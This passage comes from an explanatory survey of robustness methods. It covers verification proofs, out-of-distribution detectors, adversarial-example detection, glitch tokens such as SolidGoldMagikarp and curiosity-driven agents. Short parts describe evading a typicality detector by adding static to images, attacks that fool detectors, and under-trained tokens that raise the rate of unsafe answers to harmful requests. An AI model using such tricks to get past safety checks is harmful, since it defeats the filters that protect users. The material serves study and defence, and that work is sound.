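The guarantee uses only one measure of distance. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that bell-curve noise certifies a round region, and that researchers had to develop other kinds of noise for other shapes. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left hardly changes how it looks, but it can change so many pixel values that the shifted photograph is far outside the certified region.

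### Proofs about ordinary software

Programs that people write by hand have even more possible inputs than most neural networks, yet proofs about them now cover much more. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a software verification company.

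The proofs cover 239 small test programs that call the libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says the proven property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The property holds for inputs of up to 64 megabytes, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

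A simple loop shows how one argument can cover every input. Suppose a program copies a file into a block of memory with room for n bytes. It numbers the bytes from 0, copies them one at a time, and stops when its counter reaches n. Before each copy, the counter is at least 0 and less than n. If this holds for one copy, it holds for the next, because otherwise the program would have stopped. So no byte lands outside the block, whatever the file contains.

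Programmers rely on facts like this when they write a loop, and a proof can state them explicitly. Training a neural network provides no such facts, so a verifier has to work through the network's units.

Even so, the software proofs are long, at 180 million lines in total (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). People don't have to read them, because a separate program called Rocq checks every step (RBC-Ukraine, *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, "Hidden bugs in software"). The work also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. The guarantees apply to programs that do one thing at a time, in a simplified model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

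Google DeepMind has since proved that the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal matches a written description of what it should do. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, this took 1.2 million lines of proof for the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million to connect that reasoning to the processor's instructions.

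### The need for a written specification

All these proofs start from a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. Somebody has to write the specification, and Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use the software.

A specification can help find bugs even without a full proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which Claude looked for 21 known bugs by writing informal arguments that the code was correct. It found 8 when it had to guess which rule the code should follow, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule.

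"No memory error" is easy to specify. Whenever the program reads or writes at an address, that address must be at or above the start of an allocated block and below its end. The computer already has all three numbers, so a proof can refer to them directly.

Nobody can specify "this picture shows a cat" in the same way, because the specification would have to define which of the 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible small images show cats. A formula that did so would be a perfect cat classifier, and nobody would need to train a network. Verifiers therefore prove a substitute property, such as "every image within 8/255 of this photograph gets the same label". A person still has to label the photograph, and the proof doesn't cover a cat in a different pose.

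The ACAS Xu properties are easier to write because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. But they too are substitutes for the real goal, because none of the ten guarantees that the aircraft will miss each other. That also depends on how both aircraft move after the advice. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work that had identified situations in which an ACAS X controller's advice prevents a collision.

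Some researchers use another network to help write the specification. In one VNN-COMP test set, a generator takes a distance and four other numbers and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. The verifier then checks whether a second network estimates the distance correctly, working with five inputs instead of thousands of pixel values. The verifier α,β-CROWN answered 20 of the 21 questions in the set. But a proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw, and only if it draws the vehicle at the distance it was given.

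The researchers verify the sentence classifiers in a similar way. For a question such as whether the user is talking to a robot, they generate rewordings, convert each into 30 numbers, and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Any violation it finds may be at a point that matches no real sentence, and rewordings that the researchers did not generate may lie outside the box.

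## Density models: using surprise to flag strange inputs

A proof covers only the inputs that its specification describes. For other inputs, a system might at least detect that they are strange and decline to answer. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed doing this with a second model, which learns how common different kinds of input are in the training data. The system rejects any input whose probability under this model is too low.

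For images, the second model estimates a probability density, meaning probability per unit of volume. The negative logarithm of this density is the surprisal, and dividing that by the number of values in the image gives bits per dimension. A lower score means less surprise. A model that gave all 256 levels of every value the same probability would score 8 on every image. A developer can set the threshold so that, say, 99% of ordinary photographs held back from training score below it.

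### House numbers and photographs

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea by training Glow, a density model, on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then giving it other images of the same size, including photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection.

| Images | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs used in training | 3.386 |
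| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
| A plain grey image | 0.589 |
| Random pixel values | 15.773 |

A threshold would catch the random pixels but miss the house numbers, which score 1.075 bits per dimension lower than new photographs of the right kind. Over an image's 3,072 values, that adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the model gives a typical house number a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical new photograph of the right kind.

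Two other types of density model besides Glow also gave house numbers a higher density than the photographs. Averaging five Glow models did not fix the problem, and neither would stopping the training early. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing. But the problem does not occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than house numbers.

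### High density and typicality

Part of the explanation is that in many dimensions, the point with the highest density can be very unlike a typical sample. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, each value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At a distance r from the centre, the density is proportional to

e^(−r²/2)

The density is highest at the centre, where every value is zero. But a sample's squared distance from the centre, r², is the sum of 3,072 squared values that each average 1, so it averages 3,072, and r is usually close to √3,072, or about 55.4. About 95% of samples lie between 54 and 57 units from the centre, and fewer than one in ten trillion lie within 50.

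The density at the centre is e¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁶⁶⁷, times as high as at a typical sample. Samples still almost never land near the centre because that region has so little volume. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2³⁰⁷², and the volume grows faster than the density falls until the radius reaches about 55 units.

If the centre stands for a plain grey image, that image has the highest density, yet the distribution almost never produces anything like it. A rule that rejects only low-density images would accept the grey one. Similarly, Nalisnick and colleagues' model gave pictures of house numbers a high density but never generated pictures like them.

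Glow uses a normal distribution directly. It is a reversible network that turns an image x into 3,072 numbers z, which should look like a sample from a standard normal distribution if x is an ordinary photograph. The density of the image is then

log density(x) = log density(z) + log(stretch at x)

where the stretch is the factor by which the network expands a small volume around x. House numbers scored slightly lower than photographs on the first term and much higher on the second. But when the researchers built a version with the same stretch for every image, house numbers still got the higher density.

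### Why simple images score well

Density models can predict much of an image from neighbouring pixels, which makes smooth images easy for them. Take a simple model that guesses that each value equals its neighbour's, with an error that follows a bell curve. If the errors have a typical size of σ in the training photographs and s in a new image, the average surprisal is

log₂(σ√(2π)) + s²/(2σ² ln 2) bits per value

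With σ at 10 brightness steps, a new photograph like the training ones also has s = 10 and scores 5.4 bits. A plain grey image has no errors and scores 4.6 bits. Random static has errors of about 105 steps and scores 83 bits. Although the training photographs determine σ, any smoother image scores lower than they do.

Nalisnick and colleagues give a related explanation. Images of house numbers have nearly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs, but their total variance is about 18% lower, so they are closer to the middle of the distribution. The researchers also moved the pixel values of both sets towards grey, which raised the density of both.

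Variance alone probably explains only a small part of the gap. In the formula above, with the spread of the pixel values in place of the errors, an 18% lower variance would save about 0.13 bits per dimension, while Glow's gap was 1.075. Most of the rest likely comes from how easily a model can predict each pixel from those around it. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, makes a similar point about directions in which the training data hardly vary. An unfamiliar image close to the peak in those directions can get a higher density than the real data.

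### Typicality tests

If ordinary photographs have a surprisal near 3.4 bits per dimension, an image that scores 2.4 is suspicious too. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed rejecting inputs whose surprisal is either too high or too low. For a batch of M images, the test is

|average surprisal of the batch − average surprisal of the training images| > ε

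The threshold ε was chosen so that the test would wrongly flag about 1% of ordinary batches. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten.

The test did much worse with CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs in 100 classes, flagging only about 20% of batches even with 150 photographs in each. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the average surprisal of the training faces was closer to that of CIFAR-10 photographs than to that of new faces. No threshold on this difference could flag the photographs and accept the new faces.

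A real system may also have to judge one image at a time. If a batch contains nine ordinary images and one house number, the average shifts only a tenth as much as it would with ten house numbers.

The comparison with a normal distribution also has limits. If Glow's numbers z followed one, a simpler test could flag strange images by measuring how far their z lies from the sphere of radius 55.4. That test flagged only 35% of batches of 25 house-number images.

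Typicality also depends on having a good model. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024) applied the test to GANs, image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network. The generators' own training photographs failed the test, and pictures of house numbers sometimes came closer to passing. Nalisnick and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing batches of inputs with the training images instead of with samples from the model.

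An attacker could get past the test because it checks only one score. Images of house numbers score about 2.4 and random static about 15.8, so adding a little static to a house-number image should raise its score to exactly 3.4.

### Likelihood ratios

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried to remove the advantage of simple images by using two density models. They trained the first in the ordinary way. For the second, the background model, they replaced randomly chosen pixels in the training images, typically 10% to 20% of them. This damages the shapes of objects but leaves general properties such as the amount of empty background. The score is

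log density under the main model − log density under the background model

An empty background makes both densities high, so its effect largely cancels out. The score then mostly reflects the evidence that the image contains the kinds of object in the training set, and a low score marks the image as strange.

Researchers usually measure such detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen strange input as stranger than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

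| Ordinary inputs | Strange inputs | Density alone | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| DNA from known bacteria | DNA from bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The first two results are large improvements, but the gain on DNA was much smaller. The main confounding factor there was the share of the letters G and C, which varies between bacteria and strongly affects the density. The ratio mostly corrected for this, but the unknown bacteria were often close relatives of the known ones, and closer relatives were harder to detect. The researchers also used a separate set of strange inputs to choose the background model's settings, so the method works best when developers have some idea of what to expect.

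Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that even a perfect density model would not solve the problem. Deciding whether an input is strange requires comparing its density among ordinary inputs with its density among strange ones, and a model of ordinary inputs provides only the first.

In one of their examples, ordinary inputs come from a bell curve centred on 0 and strange inputs from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary inputs flags numbers far from 0 in either direction. It therefore flags −2, which is much more likely to be ordinary than strange. Its AUROC is about 0.86. Flagging only large positive numbers would achieve 0.92, but a developer would have to know that the strange inputs lie in that direction.

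Developers have tried many other corrections, such as adjusting for an image's complexity. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that these corrections still base the decision on one or a few numbers calculated from the overall density.

### Detectors built on a classifier

Density models are still worse than classifier-based methods at detecting strange images, according to *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). One classifier-based method flags an image when the classifier's highest class probability is low. Others flag an image when its features, the numbers the classifier computes just before choosing a label, are far from those of the training images.

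These methods can fail because a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and a feature-distance detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Low confidence is also a poor sign of strangeness, since an ordinary photograph containing both a desk and a chair may be hard to label. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network design. The confidence method's AUROC was 0.91 when the classifier had labelled the ordinary images correctly, but only 0.68 when it had mislabelled them. The GRAM detector, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 0.90 in both cases. So Li and colleagues'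 criticism applies less strongly to some feature-based methods than to confidence.

No detector was best for all 56 networks. Training methods that made a network more accurate than the standard one tended to make detection slightly worse, so a developer who improves the classifier may need to choose a new detector.

The next table gives recent results from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses CLIP on photographs, and *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), which covers medical images. The last column is the share of strange images that the detector misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. Random guessing at the same rate would miss 95%.

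| Ordinary images | Strange images | Detector | AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | CLIP-based | 1.00 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CLIP-based | 0.92 | 37% |
| ImageNet | Textures | CLIP-based | 0.97 | 18% |
| ImageNet | Similar objects from other classes | CLIP-based | 0.84 | 61% |
| Medical images | Related medical images | ViM (features and confidence) | 0.81 | 49% |
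| Medical images | Related medical images | Confidence only | 0.53 | 92% |

Detectors now do very well on images that look nothing like the training set, but they miss a large share of the unfamiliar images that resemble it, which people may also be less likely to notice. In one of the medical tests, a classifier of surgical instruments had an average confidence of 79% when it labelled familiar images "grasper" and 94% when it gave that label to images from a different kind of operation.

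One detector in the medical study, MDSEns, reached an average AUROC of 0.96. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this score may be misleading, because the detector largely responds to changes in equipment and image style. It did much worse when the cell type changed but the scanner stayed the same.

### Detecting attacks

All of these benchmarks use strange images that nobody designed to fool the detector. An attacker can search for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector doesn't flag. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detection and classification are closely linked. Many researchers had expected detection to be easier, since a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

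Suppose a detector can handle changes of up to a distance ε. This means that it accepts the original photograph and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, return that label.
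2. If it rejects the image, search every image within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the original photograph is within ε/2 of the altered image and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered image, so it is at most ε from the original, and the detector's label for it must be correct.

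Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in a group of three but correct only one.

The proof requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The measures usually used to limit pixel changes satisfy it, but the one usually used for attacks that cover part of the picture with a patch does not.

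Nobody could run this classifier because it would have to search too many images. If the detector handles changes of 8 brightness steps, the search covers 4 steps either way for each of 3,072 values, or about 10²⁹³¹ images. Tramèr argues that the result still matters because researchers know of no way to make classifiers much more robust just by giving them more computation when they label an image. A detector with a very high score would therefore imply a surprising breakthrough in classification.

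Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. One detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 for changes up to a length of 2.9. That implies a classifier with the same accuracy for changes up to 1.45, where the best known classifier achieved 30%. Most of the 14 evaluations had used fixed attacks that did not adapt to the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of these defences.

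Results for methods with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. One detector had a proven accuracy of 37% for changes of up to 8 steps, and a classifier had 39% for changes of up to 4. The option to reject an image therefore seems to roughly double the size of change a method can handle at similar accuracy. By the same reasoning, a detector with more than 75.28% accuracy against changes of 16 steps would imply that a classifier can beat the current CIFAR-10 record for 8 steps.

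### False alarms

When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms are false, as with the chatbot filter, where 98% of refusals were mistaken. Suppose a service receives a billion inputs, 100 of them attacks, and its detector catches 90% of the attacks but wrongly flags one ordinary input in a thousand. It will flag 90 attacks and about a million ordinary inputs.

| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
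| Attacks | 100 | 90 |
| Ordinary inputs | 999,999,900 | About 1,000,000 |

Only about one alarm in 11,000 is real. At one minute per alarm, checking them all would take one person more than 2,000 eight-hour days. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in 100 million. The image detectors in the benchmark table wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images, a rate that would produce 50 million false alarms here.

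The alarms are still useful, since a flagged input is about 900 times as likely to be an attack as an input chosen at random. A second detector with the same accuracy could check the million flagged inputs automatically. If its errors were independent of the first one's, 81 attacks and about 1,000 false alarms would remain, which people could check in two or three days. Errors are seldom independent, though, because an unusual but harmless input may well set off both detectors.

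Flagging is more useful when strange inputs are common. Suppose a clinic processes 1,000 scans, of which 100 are of a kind its classifier never learned. At ViM's average accuracy in the table, the detector would flag about 51 of those 100 scans and 45 of the 900 ordinary ones, and a doctor could look at all 96.

In DNA sequencing, the share of strange inputs can be much higher. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of sequences come from bacteria nobody has identified yet. Suppose the share is 70%, and a detector catches 80% of the unknown sequences while wrongly flagging 47% of the known ones, which is roughly how well the likelihood ratio did. About 80% of the flagged sequences would be unknown. Among the sequences left unflagged, 53% would come from known bacteria, compared with 30% before filtering. That is an improvement, but not enough for a doctor to rely on.

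A detector's usefulness also depends on how much harm a false alarm can do. A phone app can ask for another photograph with little inconvenience, but a car that brakes hard for no reason may cause a crash. That risk was the reason for Uber's one-second delay. Typicality tests work better when a fault affects many inputs in a row. If a hospital replaces a scanner and every image changes slightly, a detector can compare whole batches and alert the staff that the classifier may need retraining.

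## Learning from prediction error: untrained tokens and curiosity-driven agents

A density model can use surprise to flag unusual inputs. Most learning systems also use surprise to adjust themselves, making larger corrections when their predictions are further from what happened. This works well for recurring mistakes but fails for inputs that never appear in training, because they produce no error to learn from. It also fails for inputs that nobody can predict, which keep causing errors however long the system trains.

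### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how animals learn that one event signals another, such as a light that comes on before food arrives. *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees* is one of many later studies to use it. In the form given in *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning*, the animal's expectation v changes after each trial:

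new v = v + α(λ − v)

Here λ is the outcome, λ − v is the prediction error, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.2, the outcome is always 1, and the animal starts with no expectation. The first error is 1, so v rises to 0.2. The second error is 0.8, so v rises by a fifth of that, to 0.36. The third trial raises v to 0.488. After 20 trials v is about 0.988, and the next trial adds only 0.002.

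If several signals are present, the animal's prediction is the sum of their strengths. Suppose a light already has a strength of 1, and the experimenter adds a tone, so that the two together always come before food. The light already predicts the food perfectly, so the error is zero and the tone gains no strength. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, trace this idea to Leon Kamin, who studied the effect in the 1960s and suspected that animals learn about events only to the extent that the events surprise them.

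The rule does not fully describe how animals learn. For example, an animal that has often heard a tone with no consequence is slower to learn later that the tone signals food. The rule predicts no such delay, because the early trials involved no prediction error. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* calls the rule the cornerstone of its field but acknowledges that it has crucial shortcomings.

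Siegel and Allan note that the rule is mathematically equivalent to the delta rule, which trains simple neural networks. The delta rule is gradient descent on the squared error. The slope of ½(λ − v)² with respect to v is −(λ − v), so a step downhill moves the prediction v towards the outcome λ in proportion to the error.

### The same correction in a language model

A language model gets its probabilities for the next token by computing a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converting the scores:

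pⱼ = e^(zⱼ) / (sum of e^(z) over all tokens)

With surprisal as the loss, measured in natural logarithms, the slope with respect to zⱼ is pⱼ − yⱼ, where yⱼ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. Gradient descent goes downhill, so it pushes each score in proportion to

yⱼ − pⱼ

which is the target minus the predicted probability. Suppose the model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.5, "floor" 0.3 and "mat" 0.2, and the next word is "mat". The corrections are −0.5, −0.3 and +0.8. If the model had given "mat" 0.99, its correction would have been only +0.01.

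Training makes these corrections by changing the network's weights, which include two lists of numbers for each token, an input vector and an output vector. The network receives a token's input vector when the token appears in the text. It turns the preceding text into another list of numbers, h. To score a token, it multiplies each number in h by the matching number in the token's output vector and adds the products. Each training step therefore changes token j's output vector in proportion to (yⱼ − pⱼ) × h.

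A token that is in the vocabulary but never occurs in the training text always has a target of 0. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, its probability starts near 1 in 50,257, and training pushes it down until almost no error is left. Training has then correctly adjusted the token's output vector so that the model almost never predicts it.

Prediction error never changes an untrained token's input vector. The network uses the vector only when the token appears in the text, which never happens during training, so its gradient is exactly zero at every step. The vector keeps its random starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, which makes weights slightly smaller at each step. If a user later types the token, the network receives thousands of numbers that have no connection with the text they stand for, even if all the other weights are well trained.

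Some models, including GPT-2, use the same vectors for input and output, so training updates to a token's output vector also change its input vector. But these updates move every token absent from the training data in much the same direction, which probably makes such tokens hard for the network to tell apart.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

A token that is absent from the training data can get into the vocabulary because developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, often from different text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. A username that appears thousands of times in the text used to build the vocabulary can end up with its own token, even if the developers later remove the pages it came from before training.

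Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, described how GPT-2 and GPT-3 responded to such tokens. While grouping tokens with similar vectors, they kept finding the same odd strings near the centres of the groups. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space at the front. When they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat these strings, it often produced an unrelated word, an excuse or an insult. For example, when asked to repeat "GoldMagikarp", it once answered "You said 'slaught'."

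Their follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), lists 374 suspicious tokens, 133 of which they judged "truly weird". It also reports a test on three smaller models, in which each prompt showed three examples of a string being repeated and then gave a new string.

| Model | 85 anomalous tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
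| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The models repeated random letters and digits about as well as English words, so strange text alone was not the problem. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, breaks a nonsense string into short pieces that appeared many times in the model's training data, but it turns " SolidGoldMagikarp" into a single token that hardly appeared there.

Readers commenting on LessWrong's copy of the first post, *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, traced several of the names to members of a Reddit forum where people count upwards one number at a time. The busiest members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments. The readers guessed that the text used to build the tokenizer included these comments and that OpenAI filtered them out before training the model. ChatGPT seemed to have stopped mishandling the tokens by mid-February 2023.

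### Finding untrained tokens

An untrained input vector stays small or close to its starting point, so anyone with the model's weights can search for such vectors. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) ranked tokens by the length of their input vectors. For models that use the same vectors for input and output, they instead measured how closely each vector's direction matched those of tokens known to be unused. They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens in its vocabulary, one at a time. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

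| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

The first four rows are good evidence that under-trained tokens result from training a model on different text from that used to build its tokenizer. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use nearly the same tokenizer, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the text used to build it. OLMo has about 18 times as many under-trained tokens. GPT-J likewise uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on other text, and it has three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL.

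OLMo's training data are public, so Land and Bartolo could also check their ranking against how often each token occurs in those data, and the two agreed closely. Testing only the top 2% of the ranking caught more than 90% of the tokens they found by testing almost the whole vocabulary. Testing so few probably misses more in Qwen1.5, where 83% of the tested tokens failed and there is no reason for the failures to stop at the 2% cutoff.

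A very small amount of text can create these tokens. The developers of StarCoder2, a code-writing model, published the text used to build its tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo traced several of its long under-trained tokens to one document that repeated a string of placeholder Latin.

Newer models still have the problem. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 11.9% to 19.5% of tokens. They could not repeat 6.8% to 9.6% of tokens, which is still far above Land and Bartolo's figures.

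Much of the difference comes from how each group tested tokens. Tang and colleagues required an exact copy, while Land and Bartolo counted only tokens that a model almost never produced and left out tokens that contain part of a character. Lack of training cannot explain all the new failures. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 have the same vocabulary, but 22,026 tokens fail in the smaller model and 15,878 in the larger one, so some failures probably reflect the model's general ability.

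### Replacing the bad tokens

Tang and colleagues tried the obvious repair, deleting the merges that create the failing tokens so that the model receives smaller pieces instead. This fixed 41% of the failing tokens in Qwen3.8-27B but raised the overall failure rate from 11.9% to 12.7%, because the tokenizer had built some good tokens out of bad ones. Without "rastructure", for instance, it could no longer form "Infrastructure", and the model then failed on that too.

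GlitchPatch replaces bad tokens after the tokenizer produces them, without changing the tokenizer itself. For each bad token, it searches for a sequence of good tokens that spells the same text, tests up to eight candidates on the model, and stores the best one in a table. This fixed 85.1% of failing tokens on average and cut the failure rate from 14.9% to 2.3%. When text contains no bad tokens, the model receives the same input as before. About 5% of the failing tokens in Qwen3.8-27B have no alternative spelling.

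The repair also reduced the share of unsafe answers from 23.4% to 6.1% when Tang and colleagues inserted failing tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model.

### Pairs and triples of tokens

All these methods work because a vocabulary of, say, 100,000 tokens is small enough to test in full. The number of token combinations, like the number of whole prompts, grows much too fast to test them all.

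| What is tested | Number | Time at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 10⁵ | 100 seconds |
| Pairs | 10¹⁰ | 116 days |
| Triples | 10¹⁵ | About 32,000 years |

In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) found pairs of tokens that fail even though both tokens are well trained, so checking tokens one at a time would miss them. Many characters outside the Latin alphabet take two or three bytes, and byte-pair encoding sometimes splits one, leaving a token that ends with part of the character and another that starts with the rest. Each token is common next to certain neighbours. Jang and colleagues paired tokens from different scripts whose partial characters combine into a whole one. The model had probably never seen these tokens side by side.

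They used only tokens from the better-trained half of each vocabulary, by Land and Bartolo's measure. A pair counted as a failure if the model could not repeat it with any of four prompts. For comparison, they built pairs of complete tokens with about the same amount of training.

| Model | Pairs of incomplete tokens | Pairs of complete tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48% | 0% |
| Exaone | 77% | 20% |
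| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% |

When the researchers split the same text at character boundaries, Llama's failure rate fell from 48% to 5%, even though the model had to process more tokens and would never normally see the text split that way. Command-R did not improve.

Jang and colleagues could limit their search to pairs of incomplete tokens. Llama 3.1 has only 1,224 such tokens, which form about 71,000 valid pairs, while its whole vocabulary allows about 16 billion. A good theory of why failures happen can therefore greatly reduce the search, but only for the kind of failure it describes. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a forum post, reports a failure with no such pattern, in which the words "see the below", followed by a dash, made Claude Opus 5 write strange replies, as if it were continuing an unfinished prompt. The words are all common, so testing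 single tokens would not have found this failure.

### Rewarding an agent for being wrong

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that lead to a reward. Learning is slow when rewards are rare. Suppose an agent starts at one end of a large maze and the only reward is at the other. It may wander for a long time before it receives a reward to learn from.

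One solution is to give the agent an extra reward for its own prediction errors. A large error suggests that it has reached somewhere unfamiliar. As it learns to predict the place, the reward fades and it moves on. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues proposed a widely used version:

reward = (η/2) × ‖φ̂ − φ‖²

Here φ is a list of features that a network computes from the agent's next view, φ̂ is the agent's prediction of that list, and η scales the reward. The double bars mean the length of the difference between the two lists, and squaring that length gives the sum of the squared errors. If the features are 0.2 and 0.5, the predictions are 0.1 and 0.9, and η is 1, the reward is ½ × (0.01 + 0.16) = 0.085.

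The choice of features affects what the agent is rewarded for. Pathak and colleagues trained the feature network to infer the agent's action from what the agent saw before and after it. Leaves blowing in the wind don't help with this, so the features can leave them out, and the agent gets no reward for failing to predict them.

Curiosity can work very well. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), by Yuri Burda and colleagues, reports that a curiosity-driven agent got through more than 11 levels of a Mario game without any reward from the game.

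### Reducible and irreducible error

The method assumes that errors shrink with practice. A fair coin shows why they may not. Count heads as 1 and tails as 0, and suppose an agent forecasts 0.9. Its squared error is 0.01 on heads and 0.81 on tails, an average of 0.41. For any chance p of heads,

average squared error = p(1 − p) + (p − forecast)²

The second term is reducible. For the fair coin it is 0.16, and it disappears once the agent learns to forecast 0.5. The first term, 0.25, is irreducible. An agent rewarded for its squared error would therefore receive 0.25 per flip forever, but would receive nothing in a corridor it had learned to predict.

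With a fixed learning rate, the agent would keep changing its weights in response to chance and never settle on a forecast of 0.5. The Rescorla-Wagner rule with α at 0.2 moves the forecast after every flip, and in the long run the forecast varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.17.

Random static on a television attracts a curiosity-driven agent much more strongly than a coin flip does. A 32 by 32 colour picture of static has 3,072 values, each uniformly random between 0 and 1. The best forecast is mid-grey, which has an average squared error of 1/12 per value. The total error is 256, which gives the agent about a thousand times the reward from a coin flip.

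Burda and colleagues tested this by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. This drastically slowed learning, both with Pathak's features and with features from a random network. Given enough time, some agents still learned to reach the maze's reward consistently.

Pathak's features did not protect the agent here. They can ignore whatever the agent does not control, but the agent controlled the channel, so the feature network had to use the screen to work out whether the agent had just pressed the button. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this as giving the agent a remote control.

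Burda and colleagues point out that an agent has the same problem even without true randomness if its network is too simple to learn the pattern or if the agent cannot see the information it needs. A shuffled deck of cards has a fixed order, but an agent that sees only the backs cannot predict the next card.

### Rewarding progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991 and, in the same year, a repair for its attraction to noise. The agent should receive a reward for the fall in its error:

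reward = earlier error − current error

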